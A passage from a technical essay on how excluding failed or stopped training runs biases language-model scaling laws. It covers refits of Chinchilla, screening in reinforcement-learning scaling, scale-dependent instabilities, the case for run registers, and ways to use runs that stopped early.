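| Exponent for parameters, α | 0.348 (0.02) | 0.345 (0.02) |
| Exponent for data, β | 0.366 (0.02) | 0.452 (0.05) |
| Data coefficient B | 2,085 (1,293) | 12,530 (61,650) |
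| Predicted loss at 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.97 | 2.01 |

Including the five runs barely changes the parameter exponent but raises the data exponent by almost a quarter. These runs had very little data and very high losses, so they make the penalty for limited data look steeper. They also raise the standard error on B to almost five times the value of B.

Dropping the five runs lowers the predicted loss by 0.04, which is only 2% of the total loss but about a quarter of the reducible loss. The prediction falls because the researchers estimated the loss floor from the same runs, and dropping the five lowered that estimate too. With a known floor, dropping bad runs at small scale makes a forecast more pessimistic.

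The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues had published fit the data badly with or without the five runs.

The effect on the recommended amount of data is less clear. Besiroglu and colleagues give an optimum of about 20 tokens per parameter without the five runs and 25.6 with them. But the constants they published for the 245-point fit, which includes the five runs, imply about 6 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's compute. Those constants also imply a value of 0.57 for β/(α + β), the exponent that describes how fast the best model size grows with compute, while the paper reports 0.512. One of the published values may be a misprint. The analysis code is public, so anyone who wants to use the 245-point fit should rerun the code first.

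Even after the outliers are restored, a larger gap remains, because the study covered more than 400 models and only 245 points were recovered. Whether the missing runs are a random sample of the full set cannot be determined from the recovered data.

### Screening recipes before a long run

Researchers can also leave out whole recipes by testing them in short runs and giving more compute only to the ones that work. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, a study that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour is one GPU-hour). They studied reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a language model attempts problems, a program marks the answers and the optimiser makes correct answers more likely. Most experiments used maths problems and an 8-billion-parameter model.

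Their scaling law follows a single run as it uses more compute, where the laws described so far compare the final results of many runs:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

- R(C) is the pass rate after C GPU-hours, meaning the share of correct answers on 1,000 problems kept out of training.
- R₀ is the pass rate at the start.
- A is the ceiling, the pass rate that the run would approach with unlimited compute.
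- C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half of its total gain.
- B sets how steeply the pass rate rises.

The curve is a sigmoid, an S-shape that rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. Researchers fit it to the early part of a run and use it to predict the rest.

Khatri and colleagues first tested design choices for 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours each. They chose this length because some choices become unstable beyond it, and they trained a changed recipe for longer only if it was stable. They then combined the best choices into one recipe, ScaleRL, and tested variants of it for 16,000 GPU-hours each, while their longest run used 100,000 GPU-hours.

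The starting recipe failed soon after the screening length. Beyond about 3,500 GPU-hours, more than 10% of its answers exceeded the length limit and were cut off, leaving fewer usable answers for each training step. With one change at a time, the recipe could run longer, for about 5,000 GPU-hours with a different clipping threshold (a limit on how strongly one answer can affect training), about 6,000 with higher numerical precision in the last layer, and about 7,000 with a different loss function, CISPO. All three variants would have passed a 4,000-hour screening run, although none could run much longer than these times without other changes.

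For ScaleRL, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 8,000 GPU-hours of each 16,000-hour run, and the rest of the run followed it closely. For the longest run, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours, and it closely predicted the next 50,000. In three independent runs of the recipe, the estimated ceiling varied by at most 0.015.

They also checked how the choice of formula and data affected the estimated ceiling of the longest run, which actually levelled off near 0.65. A power law fitted between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours gave a ceiling of 1.0, which would mean the model eventually solves every problem. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours lowered the estimate to 0.74. The sigmoid gave 0.645 with both windows and with no early data removed, and 0.655 when fitted to the whole run.

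Leaving out early measurements is also an exclusion rule. Khatri and colleagues normally ignore the first 1,500 GPU-hours, a cutoff they chose by seeing what worked. They published results with and without the cutoff, so readers can see that it makes little difference for a stable run.

That reassurance does not apply to the screening runs, some of which behaved erratically early on. The researchers measured the pass rate every 100 steps, or roughly every 150 GPU-hours. After they removed the first 1,500 GPU-hours, a screening run had only about 13 to 17 measurements left to fit a curve with three unknown constants.

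Screening is a legitimate way to choose a recipe. Khatri and colleagues wanted one that would survive a long run, and there was little point in using 100,000 GPU-hours on one that broke down after 3,500. They described the screening and explained why they did it. They also tested their chosen recipe on later measurements that were not used in the fit.

Screening does not show how well the method would predict the results of a new recipe. The good predictions apply to stable recipes, and nobody knows at the start of a run whether a new recipe is stable. If it later becomes unstable, its early measurements may fit the curve well and still give a forecast that is far too high. To allow for this, a forecaster would need to know how many recipes passed the short test and then failed. The paper reports total GPU-hours and several examples of failure, but not how many runs were launched or how each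 one ended.

The share of answers that hit the length limit is some evidence of instability that doesn't depend on whether a run followed its curve, so the claim need not be circular. Training usually broke down when this share reached 10 to 15%, while ScaleRL stayed below 5% for more than 90% of training on the smaller model. A forecaster can track the share during a run and can see it rise before the pass rate falls, though Khatri and colleagues did not test how often this check would miss a failure or raise a false alarm.

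Researchers can also reject the best recipe after a short test if they compare only current scores. With a longer limit on answers, ScaleRL had a higher estimated ceiling (0.645 against 0.610) but improved more slowly at first. According to the fitted curves, after 4,000 GPU-hours the standard version would have made 70% of its eventual gain and the longer-answer version only 12%. Khatri and colleagues avoided this mistake by comparing estimated ceilings, but those estimates are less certain in a short run than in a long one because there are fewer measurements.

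How much a design choice helps also depends on the rest of the recipe. In the screening runs, higher precision in the last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Removing it from the finished ScaleRL recipe made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, but higher precision did help Scout, a much larger model. A recipe that fails a screening test might therefore work after another change or at another size.

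### Failures that depend on scale

If a recipe fails only at large scale, the small-scale data has no failed runs to leave out, but a forecast based on it can still be badly wrong for the next run launched.

In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained language models of different sizes at seven learning rates between 0.0003 and 0.3. In one set of experiments, larger models diverged at lower learning rates than smaller ones. A learning rate that worked well in every small run could therefore make a larger model diverge.

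The cause was growth in the attention logits, the scores that determine how much a model draws on each earlier token. When these scores get very large, the model draws almost entirely on a single token, and training can fail. A technique called qk-layernorm prevents this by rescaling the numbers used to compute the scores. With it, Wortsman and colleagues could train a 1.2-billion-parameter model even at the highest learning rate.

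They needed a way to compare model sizes without throwing away the failed runs, so they defined learning-rate sensitivity:

sensitivity = average over learning rates of [min(final loss, initial loss) − best loss]

If a run ends with a higher loss than it had before training, the formula uses the initial loss instead. The run then counts as having learned nothing, and an infinite loss cannot overwhelm the average.

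In an invented example, the best run ends with a loss of 3.0. An untrained model gives roughly equal probability to each of the 32,101 tokens in the vocabulary that Wortsman and colleagues used, so its loss is about ln(32,101), or 10.4.

| Learning rate | Final loss | Amount above the best loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 3.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.001 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.003 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.01 | 3.1 | 0.1 |
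| 0.03 | 3.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.1 | Diverged | 7.4 |
| 0.3 | Diverged | 7.4 |

The sensitivity is 2.2. Without the two diverged runs it would be 0.12, and the learning rate would seem to make almost no difference. In a case like this, the measure mostly reflects how many learning rates failed. It also depends on the range of learning rates the researchers test. A high value does not mean that a carefully tuned run is likely to fail, because an experienced team would avoid the extreme settings.

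Even with qk-layernorm, larger models were more sensitive to the learning rate. Sensitivity rose faster when Wortsman and colleagues added layers than when they widened them. A longer warm-up, the initial period when the learning rate gradually rises, reduced sensitivity, especially in the larger models. As models grew, the μParam method kept the best learning rate about the same but did not make them less sensitive to other rates. For a team that always uses the best rate, keeping that rate steady may matter more than reducing sensitivity.

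More recent results are mixed on whether larger models fail more often. In the reinforcement-learning study, the larger Scout model hit the length limit in fewer than 2% of its answers and was more stable in this respect than the 8-billion-parameter model. But Scout did worse with a loss function called GSPO. Khatri and colleagues saw several GSPO runs diverge partway through training. Restarting from a good checkpoint rescued the smaller model, but Scout remained unstable after repeated restarts. They looked for a programming error and found none.

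For ordinary language-model training, van der Wal and colleagues found only weak evidence that failures are more common at larger scale. Bigger models, longer runs and different recipes can each change the risk of failure, so a failure rate measured in one setting may not hold in another.

Researchers can sometimes predict a failure before it happens. Wortsman and colleagues tracked how attention logits grew in smaller models and extrapolated the trend to a larger one. They predicted that the larger model would become unstable at a learning rate of 0.01, then trained it and confirmed the prediction. They studied slow divergence but not the sudden loss spikes that can also ruin a run.

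## Recording every run from launch to end

A laboratory that never recorded a launch cannot count it later, so readers can only check a study properly if its researchers kept records from the start. For a run register, staff open an entry before each run starts and close it with a coded reason for its end. The procedure has five steps:

1. Register the run, its purpose and its planned compute before launch.
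2. Fix the rules for stopping runs and for leaving them out of the fit.
3. Log the same measurements at set intervals.
4. When the run ends, enter an end code, the person or rule that decided, and what they knew at the time.
5. Correct mistakes by adding a new line, and never delete an entry.

### What a register revealed about antidepressants

Medical researchers have measured how much a register can change the apparent evidence. Drug companies must tell the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in advance about the trials they plan to use in an application, and send it the results. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, compared the FDA's records with journal articles for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants.

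| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

Of the 51 trials in the journals, 48 (94%) looked positive, but only 38 of the 74 in the FDA's records (51%) were. The average benefit over placebo was 0.41 standard deviations in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data.

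A list of trials would have exposed the unpublished ones but not the 11 that journals presented as positive. To find those, Turner and colleagues needed the main outcome and analysis that each company had chosen beforehand. A run register therefore needs to record the planned measurement and the exclusion rules as well as the launch. The gap between 0.41 and 0.31 is specific to these drugs and can't be used to estimate the bias in scaling studies.

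### Before launch

A system that writes its records only when a run ends can miss the runs that crash. *Evaluating Governed LLM-Driven ML Experimentation* (Wong, 2026) describes a system that avoids this problem, in which an AI model proposes small changes to a training script and a separate control program runs and records each trial. Before a trial starts, the control program writes a file that marks it as pending, and it deletes the file after recording the outcome. If the whole system crashes during a trial, the file is still there at the next start, and no new trial can begin until the interrupted one has a record.

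For comparison, Wong ran 50 trials with a log that saved only successes, and 43 of them left no record. Ordinary logs may lose a different share of runs, because this log ignored failures by design and Wong chose one of the two tasks for its very high failure rate. All 30 trials on that task failed, so their log was empty, just as it would have been if nobody had run the experiment.

A stopping rule should state the measurement, the threshold and how often to check. For example, the rule in *FAER* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a study of fine-tuning, checks the loss on a fixed set of maths problems every 16 steps. It stops the run if the loss is more than 0.05 above its lowest earlier value at two checks in a row. Three test runs with different learning rates all triggered the rule at step 32.

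The rule may have been a poor one because it was based on the loss on solutions written by people, while the model was learning from solutions written by a model. The loss could have risen simply because the two styles differ. Hu and colleagues published both the rule and the measurements, so readers can see this problem, but readers would need further tests to tell whether the training was really getting worse.

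Exclusion rules also need to be recorded in advance. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) advises researchers to commit to their test conditions before seeing any results and to report all of them, including those where their method does not win. If a rule has to change, staff can keep the old version and add the new one with a date and a reason, so that analysts can fit the curve under both.

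Registering a single run can also help in the middle of an investigation. *Pre-registration* (2026), a note posted just before a launch, describes five earlier runs whose error started climbing after step 500. All five used eight GPUs, while every healthy run of the same family used one. The plan was to repeat one of the five recipes on a single GPU, changing nothing else, with the thresholds for judging the result already set. The five bad runs belong in the register too, since they are the reason for the new one.

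### What goes into an entry

The table shows a filled-in entry for run 7 from the invented example of ten launches. Run 7 was a release candidate that the laboratory abandoned halfway. A lineage is a chain of runs in which each run continues from a checkpoint of the previous one.

| When | Field | Entry for run 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Run, lineage and parent run | Run 7, lineage 5, no parent |
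| | Purpose | Release candidate |
| | Recipe | Code version 212, settings file 31, data version 6, seed 23 |
| | Planned size and compute | 7 billion parameters, 140 billion tokens, 5.9 × 10^21 FLOPs |
| | Target quantity | Loss of a completed run at this size |
| | Stopping rule | Stop if the loss stays 0.5 above its lowest value for 2 billion tokens |
| | Exclusion rule | Leave out runs planned with fewer than 5 tokens per parameter |
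| | Measurements | Loss on a fixed text, learning rate and gradient size, every billion tokens |
| During the run | Interruptions | Two hardware faults, both followed by a restart from a checkpoint |
| | Changes to the recipe | None |
| At the end | Date and progress | 12 March, 70 billion tokens (50%) |
| | End code | Abandoned for weak results |
| | Who or what decided | Project lead; no written rule applied |
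| | What they knew | Loss 2.51; runs 1 and 2 had 2.41 and 2.43 at the same point |
| | Compute spent | 3.0 × 10^21 FLOPs, including 0.06 × 10^21 repeated after the faults |
| | Last checkpoint | In storage for one year |
| Afterwards | Use in each fit | Absent from the completed-only fit of 2 April |

Someone stopped this run after comparing it with its rivals; it never triggered the stopping rule. Without the row on who decided, an analyst might assume that the rule had ended it. Because the decision depended on that comparison, this is an informative stop, and the two rival losses show how far behind the run was.

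Most end codes correspond to the usual ways a run ends, from completion to a safety stop. A register also needs codes for setup errors, runs that continue under a changed recipe, and unknown causes. Release and use in a fit have their own fields because those decisions come after training ends.

Two people may label the same ending differently, so it helps to have a second person label a sample. Wong did a limited version of this check by comparing the control program's labels for 50 failed trials with those from a second set of automatic rules. Cohen's kappa was 0.83, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Both sets of labels came from programs, so the result does not show that two managers would agree on which runs looked weak.

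The rule against deleting entries also has to cover people and programs outside the register. In one of Wong's experiments, a fault made some trials start from the wrong files. It was discovered because each record contained a fingerprint of the starting files, a short code that changes if the files do. Wong then reran all 15 groups of trials, but the rerun scripts deleted the old records and reused their identifiers. The control program could not prevent this because the scripts ran outside it. A second copy that the research team could not edit would have preserved the original records, and reruns should get new identifiers.

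### Which attempts count as one run

Computer systems count jobs rather than training runs, and one run can involve many jobs. When an error interrupted training of the Salamandra models, staff had to submit a new job by hand, according to the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025). *OPT* (2022), Meta's report on a 175-billion-parameter language model, counts at least 35 manual restarts after hardware failures and estimates more than 70 automatic ones. Counting every restart as a launch would give over a hundred attempts and only one success.

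Hardware faults also differ in how much damage they do. *Leto* (2026) cites figures showing that a restart on the same machines was enough for 22.7% of failures across 19 large training jobs at ByteDance and 73% in a separate study with 256 GPUs. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a 65-billion-parameter model whose training had hardware problems almost every week. The team swapped in spare machines each time and continued training, so these faults would go in the interruptions field.

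| Case | How to count it | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Restart from a checkpoint with the same recipe | Same run | The interruption and any repeated compute |
| Rerun with a new seed | New run | The original run and the reason for repeating it |
| Debugging job | One run, with its purpose fixed at launch | Whether it could have supplied a result for the study |
| One member of a tuning sweep | One run | The sweep it belongs to and the number of settings in it |
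| Pause, then resumption | Same run | The dates, the reason and a deadline for resuming |
| Recipe changed midway | Old run ends and a new one begins | The shared lineage and the starting checkpoint |

A new seed makes a new run because it gives an independent result. In Krishnamachari's example, a million data packets from one network simulation are a million observations of one experiment, and treating them as separate experiments makes the margin of error far too small. Likewise, forty checkpoints from one training run count as one run.

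A laboratory could hide a failed run by labeling it a debugging job afterward. Fixing each run's purpose in the register at launch prevents this. A real debugging job stays in the register but doesn't count toward the denominator if it could never have produced a result for the question being studied.

The number of results in a tuning sweep depends on what is being measured. Each run counts as a result if the study measures how settings affect loss, but the whole sweep counts as one if the study reports only the best setting.

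Recipe changes are the hardest to count. When OPT-175B diverged during training, Meta's engineers lowered the learning rate and restarted from an earlier checkpoint. They also lowered the limit on gradient size from 1.0 to 0.3 early on. By the rule in the table, OPT-175B is one lineage containing several runs, some of which diverged. Someone checking whether a recipe trains stably should count those runs, while someone budgeting for a finished model should count the lineage. Changes planned before launch, such as a gradual fall in the learning rate, are part of the original recipe.

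Laboratories sometimes change a run's settings for reasons unrelated to its results. Marin, a project that develops language models in public, changed the batch size (the amount of data in each training step) of its 32-billion-parameter model from 8,192 to 7,680 so that three groups of chips could share it evenly, then changed it back when it moved to other hardware. Strictly, each change starts a new run. A laboratory can avoid recording so many separate runs by allowing small hardware-related changes within a limit it sets before launch.

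*BLOOM* (2022) reports on a 176-billion-parameter open model. The team set its learning-rate schedule for 410 billion tokens, an upper limit to use if compute permitted. After Hoffmann and colleagues published their scaling laws during training, the team decided to train the large models on another 25 billion tokens of repeated data. That extension counts as a new run in the same lineage. Its entry should include only the additional compute, so that the lineage total doesn't count the earlier training twice.

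### Counting from launch to fit

Reports of clinical trials often include a diagram that shows how many people entered the trial, how many left at each stage and why, and how many remained in the analysis. A scaling study can publish the same counts for its runs. The columns in this invented example group runs by number of parameters.

| Stage | Under 100 million | 100 million to 1 billion | Over 1 billion | All |
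|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registered | 36 | 20 | 10 | 66 |
| Never launched | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| **Launched** | 36 | 19 | 7 | 62 |
| Debugging only | 5 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| **Denominator** | 31 | 17 | 6 | 54 |
| Diverged | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Stopped by a tuning rule | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Hardware crash, never resumed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Abandoned for weak results | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Out of budget | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
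| **Completed** | 26 | 12 | 1 | 39 |
| Left out by a rule set before launch | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Left out after researchers saw the result | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **In the fit** | 23 | 11 | 1 | 35 |

Of the runs in the denominator, 65% were included in the fit. The share was 74% for the smallest models and 17% (one of six) for the largest. Results from the largest models usually influence an extrapolation most, so reporting only the overall figure would hide the study's main weakness.

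The count includes runs that researchers registered but never launched. These runs show where the plan changed, though they don't belong in the denominator. If a laboratory cancels its largest runs after disappointing results at medium size, readers should know that those results limited the range of the data.

### An audit that kept its failures

Hu and colleagues published a full record of this kind, although on a very small scale. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, on saved solutions to school maths problems, and compared several ways of choosing the solutions. Their record covers all 51 runs from the first phase of the project. Of these, 25 succeeded, 10 failed and 16 were blocked, mostly because they did not pass a required check.

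These 51 records also include evaluations, audits that trained nothing, and the job that generated the solutions, so 51 is the wrong denominator for a rate per training run. Twenty of the records were made while the code had unsaved changes, so the recorded version does not fully identify what ran.

In one stage, Hu and colleagues launched 12 training runs, using four selection methods with three seeds each, and report that nine halted. The detailed records allow a finer count:

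- Five runs stopped partway because the loss or the gradients stopped being finite numbers.
- Seven runs reached the planned final step.
- Four of those seven then failed a stability rule, so they never took the final test.
- Three runs received a test score.

The four runs that failed the stability rule had completed their training. A register with separate fields for end codes and exclusions would list them as completed but excluded by that rule. The right end code for the other five runs is unknown. Hu and colleagues could not tell true divergence from a limit in the computer's arithmetic because the logs did not distinguish an infinite loss from infinite gradients or record the gradient size at the failing step.

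All three runs with test scores used the same method, which trained on the full set of 256 saved solutions. The stability rule never applied to this method, because the rule compared later losses with the loss after the first pass through the data, and here the first pass lasted the whole run. We therefore can't conclude from the test scores that it was the only stable method. On the problems used for the rule's check, these three runs ended with a loss of about 3.11. The four runs that failed the rule ended with similar or lower losses, between 2.98 and 3.12.

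A log of only the successful runs would have omitted all of this. The records also show that the written plan listed the rule under a later stage, although the program enforced it in this one too, so it is useful to record both the written rule and the version of the code that enforced it.

Hu and colleagues also propose a score that includes failed runs:

V(c) = mean(A × Q) − c × [1 − mean(A)]

- A is 1 if the run finishes and receives a test score, and 0 otherwise.
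- Q is its accuracy on the test.
- c is the cost of a failure, between 0 and 1.

If two of three runs finish with an accuracy of 0.78 and c is 0.2, the score is 0.52 − 0.07 = 0.45, compared with 0.78 if only the finished runs are averaged. In the 12-run stage, the method that finished scores 0.7721 at any value of c, and the other three score −c.

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the cost is a reporting convention and isn't based on measurement. Giving failed runs an accuracy of zero is also a choice. Someone whose fine-tuning fails could go back to the original model, which scored 0.8008 on the same test. If failed runs received that score instead, with no further penalty, the three methods that never finished would beat the one that did. Reports should therefore show the completion rate and the accuracy of finished runs separately, next to any combined score.

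The parts of the project where compute was measured used only about three GPU-hours. The study covers one model, one type of maths problem and three seeds, so it gives no useful estimate of how often large pretraining runs fail. It also had no control trained on correct human solutions, so the failures could have come from the saved solutions, the selection methods or the training setup.

### What open training logs preserve

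ML Engineering's *Publicly available training LLM/VLM logbooks* (2024) lists public logs for several much larger models, including OPT-175B, BLOOM and GLM-130B. The *Salamandra Technical Report* notes that teams have rarely released complete logbooks.

The 114-page OPT-175B logbook documents the work of the engineers on call. *opt 175b*, a page of notes on the model, gives the training period as 63 calendar days and estimates from the total compute that the system was training for about 52% to 59% of the time. The range is wide because one of the model's developers gave the duration as 56 days, and the notes do not explain the one-week difference. A register with fixed fields for pauses and repeated compute would let readers resolve this without searching the logbook.

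A logbook records interventions in words, so someone still has to turn them into codes and dates. *Interactive Training* (2025) describes software that keeps a more structured record. It lets people or AI agents change settings during training and logs every intervention so that others can replay the sequence.

BigScience, the research collaboration that trained BLOOM, published records of its earlier trainings as well as its final model. BigScience's *Research workshop on large language models* links to scripts, logs and chronicles for those earlier trainings. In one of them, the group trained a 104-billion-parameter model to learn how to deal with instability, and the logs went online every hour. BigScience also has a public repository for one round of debugging, *tr8b-104B-debug5*. It holds 10.7 gigabytes in a folder called "exp12-1", and an outsider can't tell from that name why the experiment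 ended.

Marin comes closest to a register. The project says it records all its experiments in public GitHub discussion threads, and it promises in its documentation to keep failed ones too. According to Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), Marin logs the settings, code versions, data sets, measurements and output files at every step. Its account of the 32-billion-parameter model describes loss spikes over roughly the first 70,000 steps and links to the discussion thread and code for that phase.

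An outsider cannot simply count Marin's experiments and use the total as a denominator. A script generates Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports*, and people then edit the list by hand. It includes only experiments with at least one run or report, and one experiment can contain many runs.

The public record of runs for *Pre-training under infinite compute* is large but incomplete. The researchers released logs of about 2,000 runs on Marin, but they mention that many smaller runs came first and helped them decide what to try. The 2,000 runs are therefore a lower bound on the launches behind the paper. The smaller runs may not matter for every question, but an analyst would need them to count the recipes the team tried.

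### What the law asks laboratories to count

Two prominent AI laws use compute as a threshold. The European Union's AI Act (2024) presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOPs in total. It also requires providers to document training compute and time. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) sets a threshold of 10^26 operations, which counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. These provisions do not require a list of failed or abandoned runs, but other parts of the two laws, other laws, or voluntary codes could require more.

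Total compute is a poor substitute for a count of runs. In the stage that Hu and colleagues audited, nine of the 12 runs had no test score, but they used only 20% of the GPU-hours because the other three also went through a long evaluation. In other studies, one large run that fails near its end could use most of the compute. A regulator who wants to know how often training fails needs the number of launches, their sizes and how they ended.

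### Objections to keeping and sharing a register

The measurements from a training run take up almost no storage. Ten numbers at each of 1,000 points in a run come to about 80 kilobytes. Checkpoints are much larger. Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* gives the size of a full BLOOM checkpoint as 2.3 terabytes, but a register only needs to show where the last checkpoint is and when the laboratory plans to delete it. Staff time is a burden in sweeps with thousands of runs, so software has to fill in most fields. For a run that takes weeks, recording why it stopped adds only a few minutes of work.

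Trade secrets are a stronger objection, since a full entry reveals a company's recipe, spending and failures. A company could instead publish only the flow count, with runs grouped by size and end code. Outsiders could often work out which way the missing runs bias a forecast, but they would also need losses to estimate by how much. Even a count can reveal something if the largest group contains only one run. In that case the company could merge groups, or let an auditor inspect the register in confidence and publish a summary.

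A laboratory could also cheat by leaving runs out of the register. One safeguard is to publish a digital fingerprint of each entry at launch, so that an auditor can later check that nobody has changed it. Fingerprints cannot reveal runs that were never entered, so the auditor should also compare the register with the computer cluster's total use. A large unregistered run would show up as a gap between the two. Small runs could easily fall within measurement error, and selection among them can still change the slope of a scaling law.

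Some entries could be dangerous to publish, such as a record of a safety stop that describes how the model could help someone carry out an attack. The public record can give the size of the run and the code "stopped for safety" while the finding stays confidential. If even that would reveal too much, the company could delay publishing the entry. Removing such entries altogether can make capability forecasts too low.

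Publishing counts of runs by size and end code is therefore a reasonable minimum, with confidential access for auditors who need the measurements. How much a register would help auditors is less clear. Wong suggests planting errors in experiments and measuring how quickly reviewers find them with the records, but has not yet run that test.

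## Using the measurements from a run that stopped early

A laboratory that keeps the curves of its stopped runs has to decide how to use them. Entering the last recorded loss as a run's result introduces two errors.

In the invented example of ten launches, run 5 was a 7-billion-parameter model planned for 140 billion tokens. It crashed after 84 billion tokens with the loss at 2.34. The refitted law predicts a loss of 2.17 for the completed run and 2.21 for a run designed to end at 84 billion tokens, so 2.34 is too high for either. The missing tokens account for only about 0.04 of the 0.17 gap between the measured loss and the prediction for the completed run, and most of the rest comes from the learning rate.

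### Why the loss drops late in training

In a typical schedule, the learning rate peaks after the warm-up and then falls until the last step, often along a cosine curve. Each parameter update is computed from a small batch of text, so its direction is only roughly right. Large updates make fast progress but keep the parameters jittering around good values, which raises the loss. *Scaling with Collapse* (Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simplified model in which a run at a constant learning rate settles at an excess loss proportional to that rate. Lowering the rate at the end therefore removes loss that more training at the peak rate would not.

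A run that stops at 60% of its planned steps misses most of the drop in loss that comes as the learning rate decays. On a cosine schedule that ends at a tenth of the peak learning rate, the rate at that point is still 41% of the peak.

Suppose an analyst enters a loss of 2.34 as the result at 84 billion tokens, next to small runs that finished normally. The error in the logarithm of reducible loss is about 0.29, which is seven times the shift from dropping the worse half of the runs when they scatter by 5%. If the stopped run is the largest in the fit, the error makes the forecast too pessimistic.

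### The disagreement between Kaplan and Hoffmann

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues published an influential scaling law that favoured very large models trained on relatively little text. For a tenfold increase in compute, they recommended making the model 5.5 times larger and training it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and the number of tokens should grow about equally, by a factor of roughly 3.2 each.

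Hoffmann and colleagues attributed part of their disagreement with Kaplan's team to the learning rate schedule. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for every model, and had used losses from partway through as estimates for shorter runs. Those estimates were too high, so training on less data looked worse than it was. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still attributes Kaplan's result to measurements taken before training finished.

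Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, using more than 900 runs across 16 model sizes, from 5 to 901 million parameters. They reproduced Kaplan's result, then corrected its setup step by step. The exponent in the table describes how fast the best model size grows with compute. At 0.5, model size and data grow at the same rate.

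| Setup | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan's | 0.835 |
| Also counts the compute of the model's last layer | 0.706 |
| Also shortens the warm-up for small models | 0.602 |
| Also matches the learning-rate decay to each run's length | 0.571 |
| Tunes batch size, learning rate and one optimiser setting to each model size, but has no decay | 0.497 |

Kaplan's formula left out the last layer's compute, which is about 10% of the total in the larger models but up to 90% in the smallest. The warm-up lasted 1.6 billion tokens at every size. Small models could reach their best training length before the warm-up ended, so they needed extra tokens to finish it.

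Matching the decay moved the exponent by only 0.03, and the setup that came closest to Hoffmann's result used no decay. The corrections may interact, so applying them in a different order could somewhat change the measured effect of decay, but decay was clearly not the main cause.

Losses measured before the learning rate has decayed can still bias a fit. Porian and colleagues found that decay lowered the loss substantially at both small and large scales. It hardly changed the best model size, because all the runs without decay were affected in the same way. At the training lengths that mattered, Kaplan's slow schedule had lowered the learning rate by less than 1.5%. A fit that mixes finished small runs with a large run stopped before its decay can be biased because only the large run's loss is too high.

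### Finishing the decay from a checkpoint

The cleanest way to get a usable measurement from a run that stopped early is to resume it briefly while lowering the learning rate. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) tests a schedule that makes this easy by keeping the rate constant after warm-up and lowering it to zero only in a short cooldown at the end. With a cooldown over the last 20% of steps, the best results almost exactly matched those of well-tuned cosine schedules at several training lengths. In a test with 20 billion tokens, a 5% cooldown came close to matching the cosine schedule.

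If run 5 had a constant learning rate, its staff could proceed as follows:

1. Load the last checkpoint, including the optimiser's internal state.
2. Continue on new text from the same mixture while the learning rate falls to zero over 21 billion tokens, which is 20% of the new total.
3. Enter the result in the fit as a run with 105 billion tokens.

The law predicts a loss of 2.19 at that length. The cooldown would use 15% of the compute planned for the whole run, while a 5% cooldown would use about 3%.

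*Straight to Zero* (2025) compares learning-rate schedules across hundreds of models with 111 million to 1.7 billion parameters. When each schedule used its best peak rate, linear decay to zero gave the lowest loss for training at around 20 tokens per parameter. Because the shape of the decay affects the loss, a repaired run should use the same kind of decay as the finished runs in the fit. Otherwise a difference in schedule will look like an effect of scale.

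The cooldown tests started from a constant learning rate, so their results may not apply to a run that stopped partway through a cosine schedule. A laboratory could measure the error on a small model by cooling one run down from 60% of its cosine schedule and comparing it with a run planned to end at the same step.

No cooldown is necessary if every run in the study uses a constant learning rate. As Bergsma and colleagues explain, every step is then the end of a complete shorter run. The losses at these steps can be compared with one another, but not with losses from runs whose learning rate decayed.

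Staff also need a rule for which stopped runs get a cooldown. If they cool down only the runs with promising curves, they bring back the selection bias they were trying to remove.

### Extrapolating the run's own curve

If the checkpoint is gone or nobody will pay for more training, the analyst can extend the recorded curve. Model size does not change within a run, so the standard law reduces to a constant plus a data penalty:

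L(D) = E′ + B/D^β

Here E′ combines the loss floor with the penalty for model size. The analyst fits E′, B and β to the recorded losses, then uses the fit to predict the loss at the planned number of tokens.

Choshen and colleagues tested this on published training curves and concluded that a reliable estimate requires up to 30% of the full run. Their paper also gives a minimum of 30 to 40% for a different test, predicting the smallest models from the largest. They recommend discarding measurements from the first 10 billion tokens, where spikes are common. For some model families, including OPT and Pythia, this cut the error of their scaling laws from over 15% to between 4% and 10%.

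They also found that laws fitted to whole training curves predicted better than laws fitted only to the ends of runs. This may not conflict with the warning about undecayed losses, because they scored each law on several later checkpoints and not just the final loss, so a law that described mid-run losses well could score well. Their formula also ignores the learning-rate schedule. If the recorded part of a run ends before most of the decay, the formula cannot predict the late drop in loss and will tend to overestimate the final loss.

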